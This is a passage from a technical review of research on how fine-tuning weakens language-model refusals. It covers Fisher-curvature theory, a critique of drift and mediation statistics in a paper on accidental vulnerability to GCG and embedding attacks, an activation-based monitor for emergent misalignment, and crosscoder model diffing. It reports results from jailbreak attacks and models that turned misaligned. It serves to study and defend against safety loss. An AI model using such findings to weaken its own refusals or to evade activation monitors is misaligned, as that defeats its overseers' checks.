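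The drift overtakes the initial overlap when $\gamma t^2/2 = \varepsilon t$, or $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 2$, this is $t = 0.01$.

| Training time $t$ | Initial overlap, $\varepsilon t$ | Drift, $\gamma t^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Before $t = 0.01$, the overlap dominates and the loss can grow only with the square of time. Fourth-power growth is therefore possible only once the drift dominates and while the expansion is still accurate.

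Making the first update perpendicular to the sensitive directions does not protect a model for long. A developer would have to remove the overlap with those directions repeatedly. This is consistent with the success of Zhang, Hu and colleagues' method, which removes the overlap at every training step.

### A gap in the proof

The drift formula follows from the assumptions, but the fourth-power law doesn't. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of up to $C\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3$ for some constant $C$. The weights move about $t\lVert g\rVert$, so the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

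If $\gamma = 2$ again, there is no initial overlap, and $C = \lVert g\rVert = 1$, then at $t = 0.1$ the fourth-power term is 0.00005, while the error could be 0.001, 20 times as large. The proof then shows only that the loss is above a negative number, which was already certain. The fourth-power term exceeds the possible error only after $t = 2$, where an expansion for small $t$ is no longer reliable.

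The appendices do not control this error. The main proof includes the third-order term but drops it from the result. One appendix allows the Fisher matrix to change during training, and another relaxes the assumption that the aligned model is ideal, but both keep the same error term.

A small example shows that the law can actually fail. Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its output follows a normal distribution with mean $y - x^2$ and variance 1. Starting from $(0, 0)$, its safety loss is

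$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y - x^2)^2.$$

At the start, only $y$ is sensitive. With a fine-tuning loss of $-x - 2xy$, the gradient initially moves only $x$, but the curvature of the loss soon moves $y$ as well, so that $x \approx t$ and $y \approx t^2$. All three conditions hold, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 2$, and the law predicts a safety loss of at least about $t^4/2$. But the model is perfectly safe everywhere on the curve $y = x^2$, and training follows that curve closely, so the actual safety loss grows as $t^8/2$. At $t = 0.1$, it is 10,000 times smaller than the predicted minimum.

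The appendix on changing Fisher matrices adds the condition that the coupling must be stronger than the rotation of the sensitive directions, which would exclude this example. Springer and colleagues describe rotation as a minor correction, but in the example it cancels the effect. With that condition and a bound on the error, a fourth-power law might well hold, but it would apply only to models whose safe region does not bend along with the training path.

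*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls the decline of safety "inevitable" under the conditions it describes. In an abstract listed as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) seem to describe the same framework, but they claim only that fixed first-order protection "can fail" under certain conditions. The drift formula supports this weaker claim well.

It is not known whether real models meet the coupling condition. Springer and colleagues assumed it and did not measure $\gamma$, because the second-order calculation takes too much compute for large models. They also did not track the safety loss over time. Measuring that loss at a series of early checkpoints would be a fairly simple test, because the law predicts a slope of 4 on a log-log plot of loss against time, while ordinary overlap predicts 2.

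Such checkpoints would have to be very early, because in Cao and colleagues' experiments about 40% of the rise in harmful compliance came in the first eighth of training. Fourth-power growth throughout would have produced only 1/4,096 of the rise by then. This doesn't refute the fourth-power law, which describes KL divergence rather than compliance and covers only the start of training. But any fourth-power phase was probably over within the first few steps.

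### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues did test a simpler part of the theory, that updates along sharp safety directions do more damage. For each weight matrix they computed an Overlap Score,

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w),$$

where $\Delta w$ is the total weight change written as one long vector and $R$ is a random projection that shortens it to 4,096 numbers. They estimated $F$, in the same shortened space, from the original model's gradients on 100 safe answers. The score is therefore an approximate version of the quadratic loss.

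The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The "selected" Alpaca examples are those that He et al. chose because their gradients were similar to those of harmful data.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
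|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

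When training changed all the weights, bad advice produced Overlap Scores similar to those of openly harmful answers, while most of the harmless datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca data did about as much damage as bad advice, but its scores did not stand out from those of the other harmless data. This is a serious failure for the theory, which is meant to explain how harmless data can break safety. The score worked best on datasets with visibly bad content.

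With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix computed on the original model less relevant. They also suggest that second-order effects matter more under LoRA. Recomputing the Fisher matrix after LoRA training would test the first idea, and a large change in the sensitive directions would be evidence of restructuring.

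The score requires the finished weight change, so developers cannot use it as a warning before training. It also grows with the square of the size of that change, so a dataset that moves the weights further gets a higher score even if the direction of the change is no more dangerous. Dividing the score by that square would remove this effect.

### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

The Overlap Score uses a Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning changes a model's sensitivity. Guo and colleagues compared the Fisher matrix in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after safety training on about 10,000 refusals, and after further fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They computed the sharpness of each weight matrix from the gradients of refusals to 100 harmful requests. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on SciQ, a set of science questions,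 and fine-tuned it on Alpaca in the same way. For this copy, they computed sharpness from the gradients of correct SciQ answers.

Safety training reduced safety sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it near the output. The largest rise, 11.2-fold, was in the last layer, in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. The corresponding rise for SciQ was 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the path from harm to refusal fragile near the output, where their patching experiments also had the largest effect.

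The safety curvature is concentrated in a few directions, which fits the low-rank condition of Springer and colleagues. In the original model, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for SciQ. In the second-to-last layer, it accounted for 72% for safety and 22% for SciQ. As with the safety gradient, the similar wording of refusals probably explains part of this concentration. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues also suggest that the sharp directions are not specific to safety.

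The size of the curvature fits the theory less well. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility of aligned models to sharp safety directions, but safety training made Guo and colleagues' model much flatter and only slightly more robust. Under the quadratic formula, 100 times less curvature means 100 times less damage from the same update. Yet fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success by 60 percentage points in the safety-trained model, compared with 69 in the original. Either the updates were too large for the quadratic formula to hold, or this measure of sharpness does not predict fragility.

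It is also unclear whether the sharpening causes the loss of refusals or results from it. In the theory, sharp directions exist before the drift and make it damaging, but Guo and colleagues found the sharpening in a model that had already lost many refusals. Measuring sharpness and refusals together during fine-tuning would show which changes first.

Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that favors weights around which the training loss is flat. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM lowered attack success from 59.6% to 42.1% in the safety-trained Llama and from 67.5% to 24.5% in the safety-trained Qwen. This is some evidence that sharpness matters, but ASAM flattens the fine-tuning loss, not the safety loss, and Guo and colleagues did not report the safety sharpness of the resulting models. The ASAM models also scored 4 to 6 points higher on MMLU, so the method may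 have reduced the damage from fine-tuning in general, not just the damage to safety.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning hardly changes the loss landscape for harmful content. They moved the weights of Llama-3 8B Instruct along two directions, computed the loss at each point of a 20 × 20 grid, and compared the curvature of the resulting surfaces before and after fine-tuning. Their measure of structural difference is

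$$\left(1 - |\text{corr}(\nabla^2 L_{\text{before}},\, \nabla^2 L_{\text{after}})|\right) \times 100\%,$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ is the curvature at each grid point, summed over the two directions. The difference was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for ordinary instructions.

The two results can both be true, because correlation does not depend on scale. If fine-tuning multiplied the curvature by 11.2 everywhere on the grid, the structural difference would be zero. Bach and colleagues also measured the loss on harmful content, whereas Guo and colleagues measured refusals, and a model can become less likely to refuse without changing how it predicts harmful text. The result from Bach and colleagues is evidence that the shape of the loss landscape is stable along two directions, but it provides little evidence about how easily further training weakens refusals.

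### Sharpness can rise because refusals become less likely

Part of the 11.2-fold rise may follow directly from the change in behavior. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is $1 - p$. Guo and colleagues' estimate of the Fisher matrix uses products of such gradients, so it contains the factor $(1-p)^2$. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this factor grows 2,500-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.25. This could happen even if the model's features and the way they affect the output were otherwise unchanged.

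An 11.2-fold rise needs a much smaller shift. A 3.3-fold increase in $1 - p$ is enough, such as when $p$ falls from 0.90 to 0.67. Similarly, a rise in $p$ from 0.50 to 0.95 could explain the 100-fold reduction after safety training.

The experiment probably involved changes of this kind. The 100 harmful requests came from the same dataset as the safety training, so the safety-trained model had probably learned to give their refusals a very high probability. GPT-4o wrote those refusals, and the original Llama may have given their wording a low probability even when it would have refused in different words. Alpaca training then made many refusals less likely, as the rise in attack success shows. Accuracy on SciQ fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so a smaller rise in sharpness there is not surprising.

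Earlier work on smaller networks found the same relationship. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness often drops late in classifier training, once accuracy approaches 100%.

Guo and colleagues' method of estimating the Fisher matrix makes the effect larger. The matrix is defined using answers that the model generates, but they used fixed refusals, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the true Fisher and need not capture curvature. When the model can only refuse or comply, the true Fisher contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. This factor grows only 25-fold when $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

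The two-weight model shows both effects. If harmless training raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3, the probability of refusing the harmful request falls from 0.88 to 0.5. The real sharpness rises from 0.21 to 0.50, while the estimate from fixed refusals rises about 18-fold, from 0.03 to 0.50. The sharp direction remains $(1,\,-1)$.

The part of the rise that remains in the real Fisher matrix reflects an actual change in sensitivity. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how a small change in a model's logits affects its probability of giving an aligned answer. The effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now that probability. A model that refuses half the time is therefore easier to push in either direction than one that almost always refuses. It is more sensitive only because it is closer to the boundary between refusing and complying.

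This explanation does not account for the fall in sharpness that Guo and colleagues found in the middle layers. If the model has only two options, a drop in the probability of refusing multiplies the gradients in every layer by the same factor, so sharpness should have risen in every layer. Fine-tuning must have changed something else, though not necessarily the representation of harm. For example, if the last layers write larger vectors to the residual stream, the normalization step before the final matrix reduces the influence of earlier layers.

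### Separating likelihood from reorganization

If likelihood multiplies all gradients by the same factor, dividing the eigenvalues by their sum removes that factor. Guo and colleagues compared these normalised eigenvalues for safety and SciQ in the original model. Repeating the comparison on the safety-trained model before and after Alpaca training would show whether the curvature had changed in shape as well as size.

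The eigenvectors provide another check. If the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors before and after fine-tuning, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert V_1^\top V_2\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of $V_1^\top V_2$ divided by $k$. It equals 1 if they span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. In the two-weight example, it stays at 1 however much the sharpness rises. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) tracked such an overlap during ordinary training and found that the top directions of the loss curvature changed little after about 100 steps, while the next group rotated quickly. A study of safety would therefore need to fix $k$ in advance. It would also need to compare estimates from two sets of prompts on the same model, to see how much of the apparent rotation is noise.

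Even these checks can mislead when the likelihoods of some refusals change more than others. Suppose two refusals depend on perpendicular directions, and the model gives each refusal a probability of 0.99. Each direction then accounts for half of the estimated curvature. If the probability of one refusal falls to 0.5, its direction accounts for 99.96% of the curvature. The normalized spectrum changes greatly, even though each refusal still depends on the same direction.

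Matching likelihoods prompt by prompt avoids this. Researchers could compare the fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint from its safety training, using only requests that are outside the training data and that both models refuse with the same probability. If the last layer is still much sharper in the fine-tuned model, likelihood cannot be the reason. They could also take gradients of the difference between the refusal and compliance logits instead of the log-probability. This removes the factor $1 - p$, so the gradient in the two-weight model stays the same throughout training.

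Huang and colleagues compared models that behaved similarly but had different training histories. They trained base models toward a behavior, trained them away from it until their scores were close to the starting level, and then repeated the original training. Models with more training in the first stage relearned the behavior faster, despite starting the last stage with similar scores. The result held for safe answers, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews. In another experiment, models trained on refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, when compared at the same safety rate. Both results suggest that a model's training history affects its sensitivity to further training in ways that its current score does not show.

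But models with equal average scores can have different likelihoods. One model might refuse every request with probability 0.5, while another refuses half of the requests with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01. Both refuse 50% of the time, but the average value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal, is 0.25 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. The same small change in logits would therefore shift the first model's refusal rate about 25 times as much. Huang and colleagues' theory also explains faster relearning without restructuring. They assume that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays roughly stable, and attribute the speed to traces of the earlier training in the model's output probabilities.

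## Whether internal drift explains accidental vulnerability

Fine-tuning moves a model's activations, and harmful training data usually move them further than harmless data do. If this movement makes a model easier to attack, a developer could monitor and limit it during training. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko et al., 2025; presented at the IASEAI conference in 2026) argues that some features of the training data do affect a model's vulnerability by moving its activations.

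### A small rise in attack success

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA separately on six datasets. Alpaca was the harmless baseline. Three datasets covered electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two, called LAT and CB, paired harmful requests with compliant answers. They stopped training when the loss reached 1.3. They attacked each model with GCG and two similar automated searches, AutoPrompt and PEZ, and also tested the models on 400 harmful requests without any attack.

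| Training data | GCG | Average of three attacks | Direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Alpaca | 16.3% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| LAT (harmful) | 35.0% | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| CB (harmful) | 56.3% | 61.7% | 62.3% |

The rise after legal and cybersecurity training, which the paper's title calls accidental vulnerability, is very small. The rates for each attack move in steps of 1.25 points, which implies 80 requests, and the rates for separate categories of request also imply a total of 80. The largest rise, 5 points under GCG, is therefore a change of four requests. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if four requests switched to harmful answers and none switched back. Even then, if switches in either direction were equally likely, all four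 would go the same way 12.5% of the time.

Pandey and colleagues also suggest that training in a specialist field weakens safety more for some categories of request than for others. After legal training, GCG succeeded on three more copyright requests, such as writing out song lyrics, and two more requests for manipulative text, but one fewer cybercrime request. These differences are too small to support a claim about categories. When no attack was used, the model gave two more harmful answers out of 400 after legal training and three more after cybersecurity training.

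The harmful datasets clearly increased vulnerability, with CB adding 34 successful GCG attacks out of 80. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.5 points, so a general loss of ability cannot explain the increase. Pandey and colleagues also used benchmarks of toxicity, truthfulness, gender bias and emotional understanding to look for a change of persona. Scores barely moved after training on the four harmless datasets, but one truthfulness score fell from 61.8 to 44.6 after training on CB. These standard benchmarks lack open-ended questions like those Betley and colleagues used, so they could miss emergent misalignment.

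LoRA training on Alpaca severely weakened the same model's refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments but hardly affected them in this study, so there was little accidental vulnerability to explain. A likely reason is that this study used lighter training. Training all the weights usually does even more damage than LoRA.

### Drift between checkpoints

To measure internal change, Pandey and colleagues compared the model's hidden activation vector $h_t$ at training step $t$ with the vector 50 steps earlier:

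$$\Delta_{\cos}(t) = 1 - \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-50}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-50}\rVert}.$$

This drift is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and 1 if it turns by 90 degrees. The values ranged from 0.00005 to 0.012, or turns of about 0.6 to 9 degrees. The definition does not specify the prompts, the layer or the token position, although Cao and colleagues' results show that the last two matter a great deal.

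Drift in this sense measures how fast the model is moving, and is a poor measure of how far it has moved. Suppose one model's vector turns 10 degrees in the same direction in every interval, while another's alternates between turning 10 degrees and turning back. Both have a drift of 0.015 at every checkpoint. After nine intervals, the first vector is perpendicular to the original, but the second is only 10 degrees from it.

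Even the total distance from the original model would be a poor guide to safety. In the three-number example, all four models comply with the harmful prompt, but their drift from the original activations at the measured layer is 0 under rerouting, 0.13 under amplification, 0.55 under loss and 0.80 under rotation. The model still refuses after the harmless rotation, which also has a drift of 0.80.

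Pandey and colleagues tried to explain the success of an embedding attack, not the attack rates in the table above. An embedding attack adjusts the input vectors directly instead of searching for words. It is much stronger and already succeeded 62.5% of the time before fine-tuning. They ran it at ten checkpoints per dataset, and the table shows averages over those checkpoints.

| Training data | Average drift per 50 steps | Embedding attack success |
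|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.00013 | 60.9% |
| Alpaca | 0.00110 | 65.8% |
| Legal | 0.00013 | 63.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.00010 | 62.6% |
| LAT (harmful) | 0.00274 | 69.3% |
| CB (harmful) | 0.00418 | 69.8% |

The two columns rank the datasets in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which is the best evidence in the study that drift and vulnerability are related. But the embedding attack's success rate varies little across datasets. CB raised it by about 7 points, compared with 43 points for the three other attacks. Alpaca also produced 11 times as much drift as the cybersecurity data, even though those three attacks had a slightly lower average success rate with Alpaca.

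Drift and attack success also did not rise and fall together within single runs. During training on Alpaca, drift rose ninefold between step 50 and step 500, while the embedding attack succeeded 65% of the time at both steps. During training on LAT, drift fell 14-fold and attack success rose from 66% to 70%. We would expect this if vulnerability depends on the state the model has reached, since a model that has stopped changing can remain vulnerable.

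### How mediation analysis splits an effect

Pandey and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to test whether the data affects attack success through drift. The method splits the effect of a treatment $T$ on an outcome $Y$ into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable $M$ (the mediator), and a direct part, which does not. Here $T$ is a feature of the dataset, such as the toxicity of its prompts, $M$ is drift, and $Y$ is attack success.

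For example, let $T$ be 1 for toxic data and 0 for other data, and suppose that on average

$$M = 2T, \qquad Y = 5T + 10M,$$

with $Y$ in percentage points. Toxic data then raise attack success by 25 points. If we could hold drift at its old level, they would raise it by only 5 points, which is the direct effect. The other $2 \times 10 = 20$ points are the indirect effect, so drift carries 80% of the total. Drift also varies between runs for other reasons, and this variation lets a regression estimate the 10.

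The same numbers can appear when drift has no effect at all. Suppose toxic data weaken the refusal signal just before the answer by an amount $U$, which averages 1 but varies between runs. Let this weakening cause both the drift and the extra attack success:

$$M = 2U, \qquad Y = 5T + 20U.$$

Since $U = M/2$, the equation $Y = 5T + 10M$ still holds in every run, so the regression again attributes 20 points to drift. But a developer who suppressed the drift without repairing the refusal signal would still see attack success rise by 25 points.

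*Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* lists the assumptions that exclude such cases. Two of them are that nothing unmeasured influences both the treatment and the mediator, or both the treatment and the outcome. Assigning the treatment at random satisfies these. The other two are that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, and that the treatment does not affect any common cause of the two. These can fail even with random assignment, and $U$ violates both. According to *Causal mediation and sensitivity analysis for mixed-scale data*, if researchers did not randomize the mediator, the claim that they have measured every common cause of mediator and outcome is unfalsifiable.

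Pandey and colleagues did not randomize the dataset features or the drift, and their causal diagram contains only the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. It leaves out variables that could affect both drift and attack success, such as the total size of the weight change.

### Six datasets

Before the mediation analysis, Pandey and colleagues correlated 13 dataset features with attack success. The length of the answers had a rank correlation of 0.714, with a p-value of 0.00087, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ data points, the usual test statistic is

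$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

The reported p-value fits $n = 18$, which gives $t = 4.1$. The 18 points are presumably each of six datasets under three attacks. But the attack doesn't change the length of a dataset's answers, so answer length has only six independent values. With $n = 6$, $t$ is 2.0 and the p-value is about 0.11. None of the 13 correlations exceeds 0.714 in size, so none would be significant with six data points.

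The two harmful datasets also differ from the others in several ways at once, a problem that more data points of this kind would not solve. Their prompts are more toxic and their answers are longer, averaging 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 for Alpaca, engineering and law. Their answers also have a lower share of distinct words, which Pandey and colleagues use to measure variety of vocabulary. That share tends to fall in longer texts because words repeat, so it may measure little besides length. The researchers' suggestion that varied vocabulary makes models more robust therefore has weak support.

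The mediation results are as follows.

| Dataset feature | Indirect effect, through drift | p-value | Direct effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Prompt length | −0.60 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.71 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Prompt vocabulary | 0.68 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| Answer toxicity | 0.10 | <0.0002 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
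| Answer vocabulary | −0.89 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Three of the six indirect effects are not significant. Pandey and colleagues still conclude that the sentiment and vocabulary of prompts act mainly through drift, because the indirect effects account for 99% and 105% of the total effects. These percentages mean little when the indirect effects could be zero. The paper also reports a direct effect of toxic answers on attack success, but its p-value is 0.59, so the data provide no real evidence for it.

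Drift accounts for 93% of the effect of toxic prompts but only about 10% of the effect of toxic answers. These results should be similar, because the two kinds of toxicity separate the datasets in nearly the same way, with both much higher in LAT and CB than in Alpaca, engineering and law. The difference suggests that the estimates are unstable.

Pandey and colleagues say they carried the significant correlations into the mediation analysis. But that analysis lists prompt length, whose correlation was not significant (−0.25, p = 0.32), and omits answer length, which had a significant correlation. This may be a labeling error, but their conclusion still names prompt length as a key influence on a model's safeguards.

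### Drift that predicts misalignment

A better measure of drift can predict bad behavior very well. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that detects emergent misalignment from activations alone. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence.

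For each trait, they gave the original model system prompts that asked for the trait or its opposite, and subtracted the average activations to get a direction. Every 10 steps during LoRA training, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last input token. The monitor's input is the change since before fine-tuning along the seven directions:

$$\Delta s_k = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}) \cdot d_k,$$

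where $d_k$ is the direction for trait $k$. Unlike the drift measure in *Accidental Vulnerability*, this measures distance from the original model, and it does so along directions that have a known meaning.

Each model had its own predictor, trained on runs with insecure code, bad medical advice, compliance with any instruction, and math problems, then tested on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to 72 test questions were misaligned. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The predictors missed four of these and raised five false alarms, with an AUC of 0.989.

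The choice of directions mattered a lot, as the same kind of predictor did much worse with other inputs.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Size of the overall activation change | 24.0% |
| Seven style directions, such as humor and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% |

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a control that *Accidental Vulnerability* lacks. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt in Turner and colleagues' extreme sports dataset, then trained each model on either 1,000 reckless answers or the 1,000 matching safe ones. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the safe answers led to at most 0.5%. In Llama, the safe answers still caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment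 because it also uses the direction of the drift. Across all these runs, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

The monitor's accuracy depends on having dangerous runs in its training data. When Nghiem and colleagues trained it without any of the advice datasets but with the reckless sports data, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they also left out the sports data, it missed 68%. On runs that used full fine-tuning, it missed about 22% at its original threshold, partly because drift plateaued within 10 steps instead of about 60.

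### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

Drift can predict misalignment this well without causing it. In the example with the hidden weakening $U$, a monitor given the dataset and the drift would predict attack success perfectly, but undoing the drift would not change attack success. Similarly, fine-tuning could cause one change that produces misaligned answers and a separate change that shifts the model's trait scores. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor does not identify the causal mechanism.

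The timing does not show whether drift causes the vulnerability either. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behavior crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. A cause should come first, but checkpoints 10 steps apart are too coarse to show a short delay. Even if the alarm consistently came first, a common cause could be changing the activations before it changes the answers.

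In an earlier version of the study, Nghiem and colleagues measured how much of the misalignment direction found by Soligo and colleagues lay within the space spanned by the seven trait directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Only 0.34% of its squared length did, about what they would expect for a random direction. Adding Soligo and colleagues' direction to the model causes misalignment, so the trait directions, which predict misalignment well, seem to be almost perpendicular to one that can produce it. Steering the original models along the trait directions still changed their answers, but Nghiem and colleagues did not test whether removing the drift from a misaligned model restores good behavior.

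To show that drift is a cause, researchers have to change it themselves. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* did this for instruction fine-tuning, and it is the closest thing to a direct test of accidental vulnerability. Its method, ProCon, penalizes changes in how far the training examples' activations lie along the original refusal direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift of the refusal direction and the safety risks, without hurting task performance. This is much stronger evidence than a mediation estimate, because the researchers changed the amount of drift instead of only observing it. Drake and Eberstadt did the opposite for emergent misalignment, inducing misaligned answers in another model by transplanting a persona direction into it.

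These experiments show that movement along particular directions can affect safety, which is a narrower claim than the one in *Accidental Vulnerability*. Pandey and colleagues measured the movement of the whole activation vector, and most of that movement may have nothing to do with safety. A penalty during training can also preserve safety by keeping all the weights closer to their original values. Penalizing drift along random directions just as strongly would show how much of ProCon's benefit comes from the refusal direction.

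Researchers could test the original claim the same way, by fine-tuning the model on LAT and CB again while holding its overall drift to the level that Alpaca produced, and checking that it still learns to give the answers in the training data. If attack success still rose to 42.5% and 61.7%, drift of this kind could not explain the increase. If attack success was lower, they would need to repeat the test on many more datasets, including harmless ones with long answers, before attributing accidental vulnerability to drift.

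## How to tell a new internal feature from an old one

Fine-tuning may strengthen an existing feature, attach it to different prompts, erase it, or create one that the original model never had. The rerouting and amplification views predict few new features, while the damage view predicts lost or rotated ones. Measuring how far activations move does not distinguish these cases. Researchers try to do so through model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, but the results depend heavily on how the method defines a feature.

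### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) behind the persona features rebuild each activation vector from a long list of features, which researchers call a dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector $e_j$ that detects it and a decoder vector $d_j$ that gives its direction. For an activation $h$, the SAE computes

$$f_j = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b.$$

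Training adjusts these vectors until $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while only a few of the $f_j$ are above zero.

As Vetter and colleagues acknowledged, an SAE trained without the fine-tuned model would miss a feature that fine-tuning created. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary from both models. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength $f_j$ per feature. It then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate set of decoder vectors. The loss is

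$$L = \lVert h^{\text{orig}} - \hat h^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{tuned}} - \hat h^{\text{tuned}}\rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{orig}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets how strongly training favors sparse descriptions.

The last term adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, which pushes short vectors to zero. For example, if the tuned model's vector has length 1, lengthening the original model's vector from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the same change would add only about 0.005. A feature that helps reconstruct only one model's activations should therefore end up with a zero decoder vector for the other model.

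To classify a feature, researchers compare the two lengths:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}}\rVert)}\right).$$

If the value is 0.5, the lengths are equal and researchers call the feature shared. If it is 1, the feature exists only in the fine-tuned model and looks new. If it is 0, the feature exists only in the original model and looks lost.

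This measure ignores direction. Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same if it activates on the same texts, even if its direction changes. In the three-number example, rotation would give the harm feature the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These have equal lengths, so the feature would count as shared. This happens in practice, at least between models with different architectures, where *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found many "shared" features whose two vectors were nearly perpendicular and some whose vectors pointed in opposite directions.

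### Old features that look new

The penalty can also make an old feature look new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the original model than in the fine-tuned one, and the penalty can push its vector for the original model to zero.

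Suppose that whenever a concept comes up, it has strength 1 in the original model and strength 2 in the fine-tuned one. Let $\mu = 2$ and $f_j = 1$, so that the decoder vectors should have lengths 1 and 2. For an original vector of length $s$, the error is $(1-s)^2$ and the penalty is $2s$. Their total is $1 + s^2$, which is smallest at $s = 0$. For the fine-tuned vector, the total is $(2-s)^2 + 2s$, which is smallest at $s = 1$. The crosscoder therefore learns lengths of 0 and 1, which give $r_j = 1$ and make the feature look new, even though fine-tuning only amplified it. The correct lengths would have given $r_j = 0.75$.

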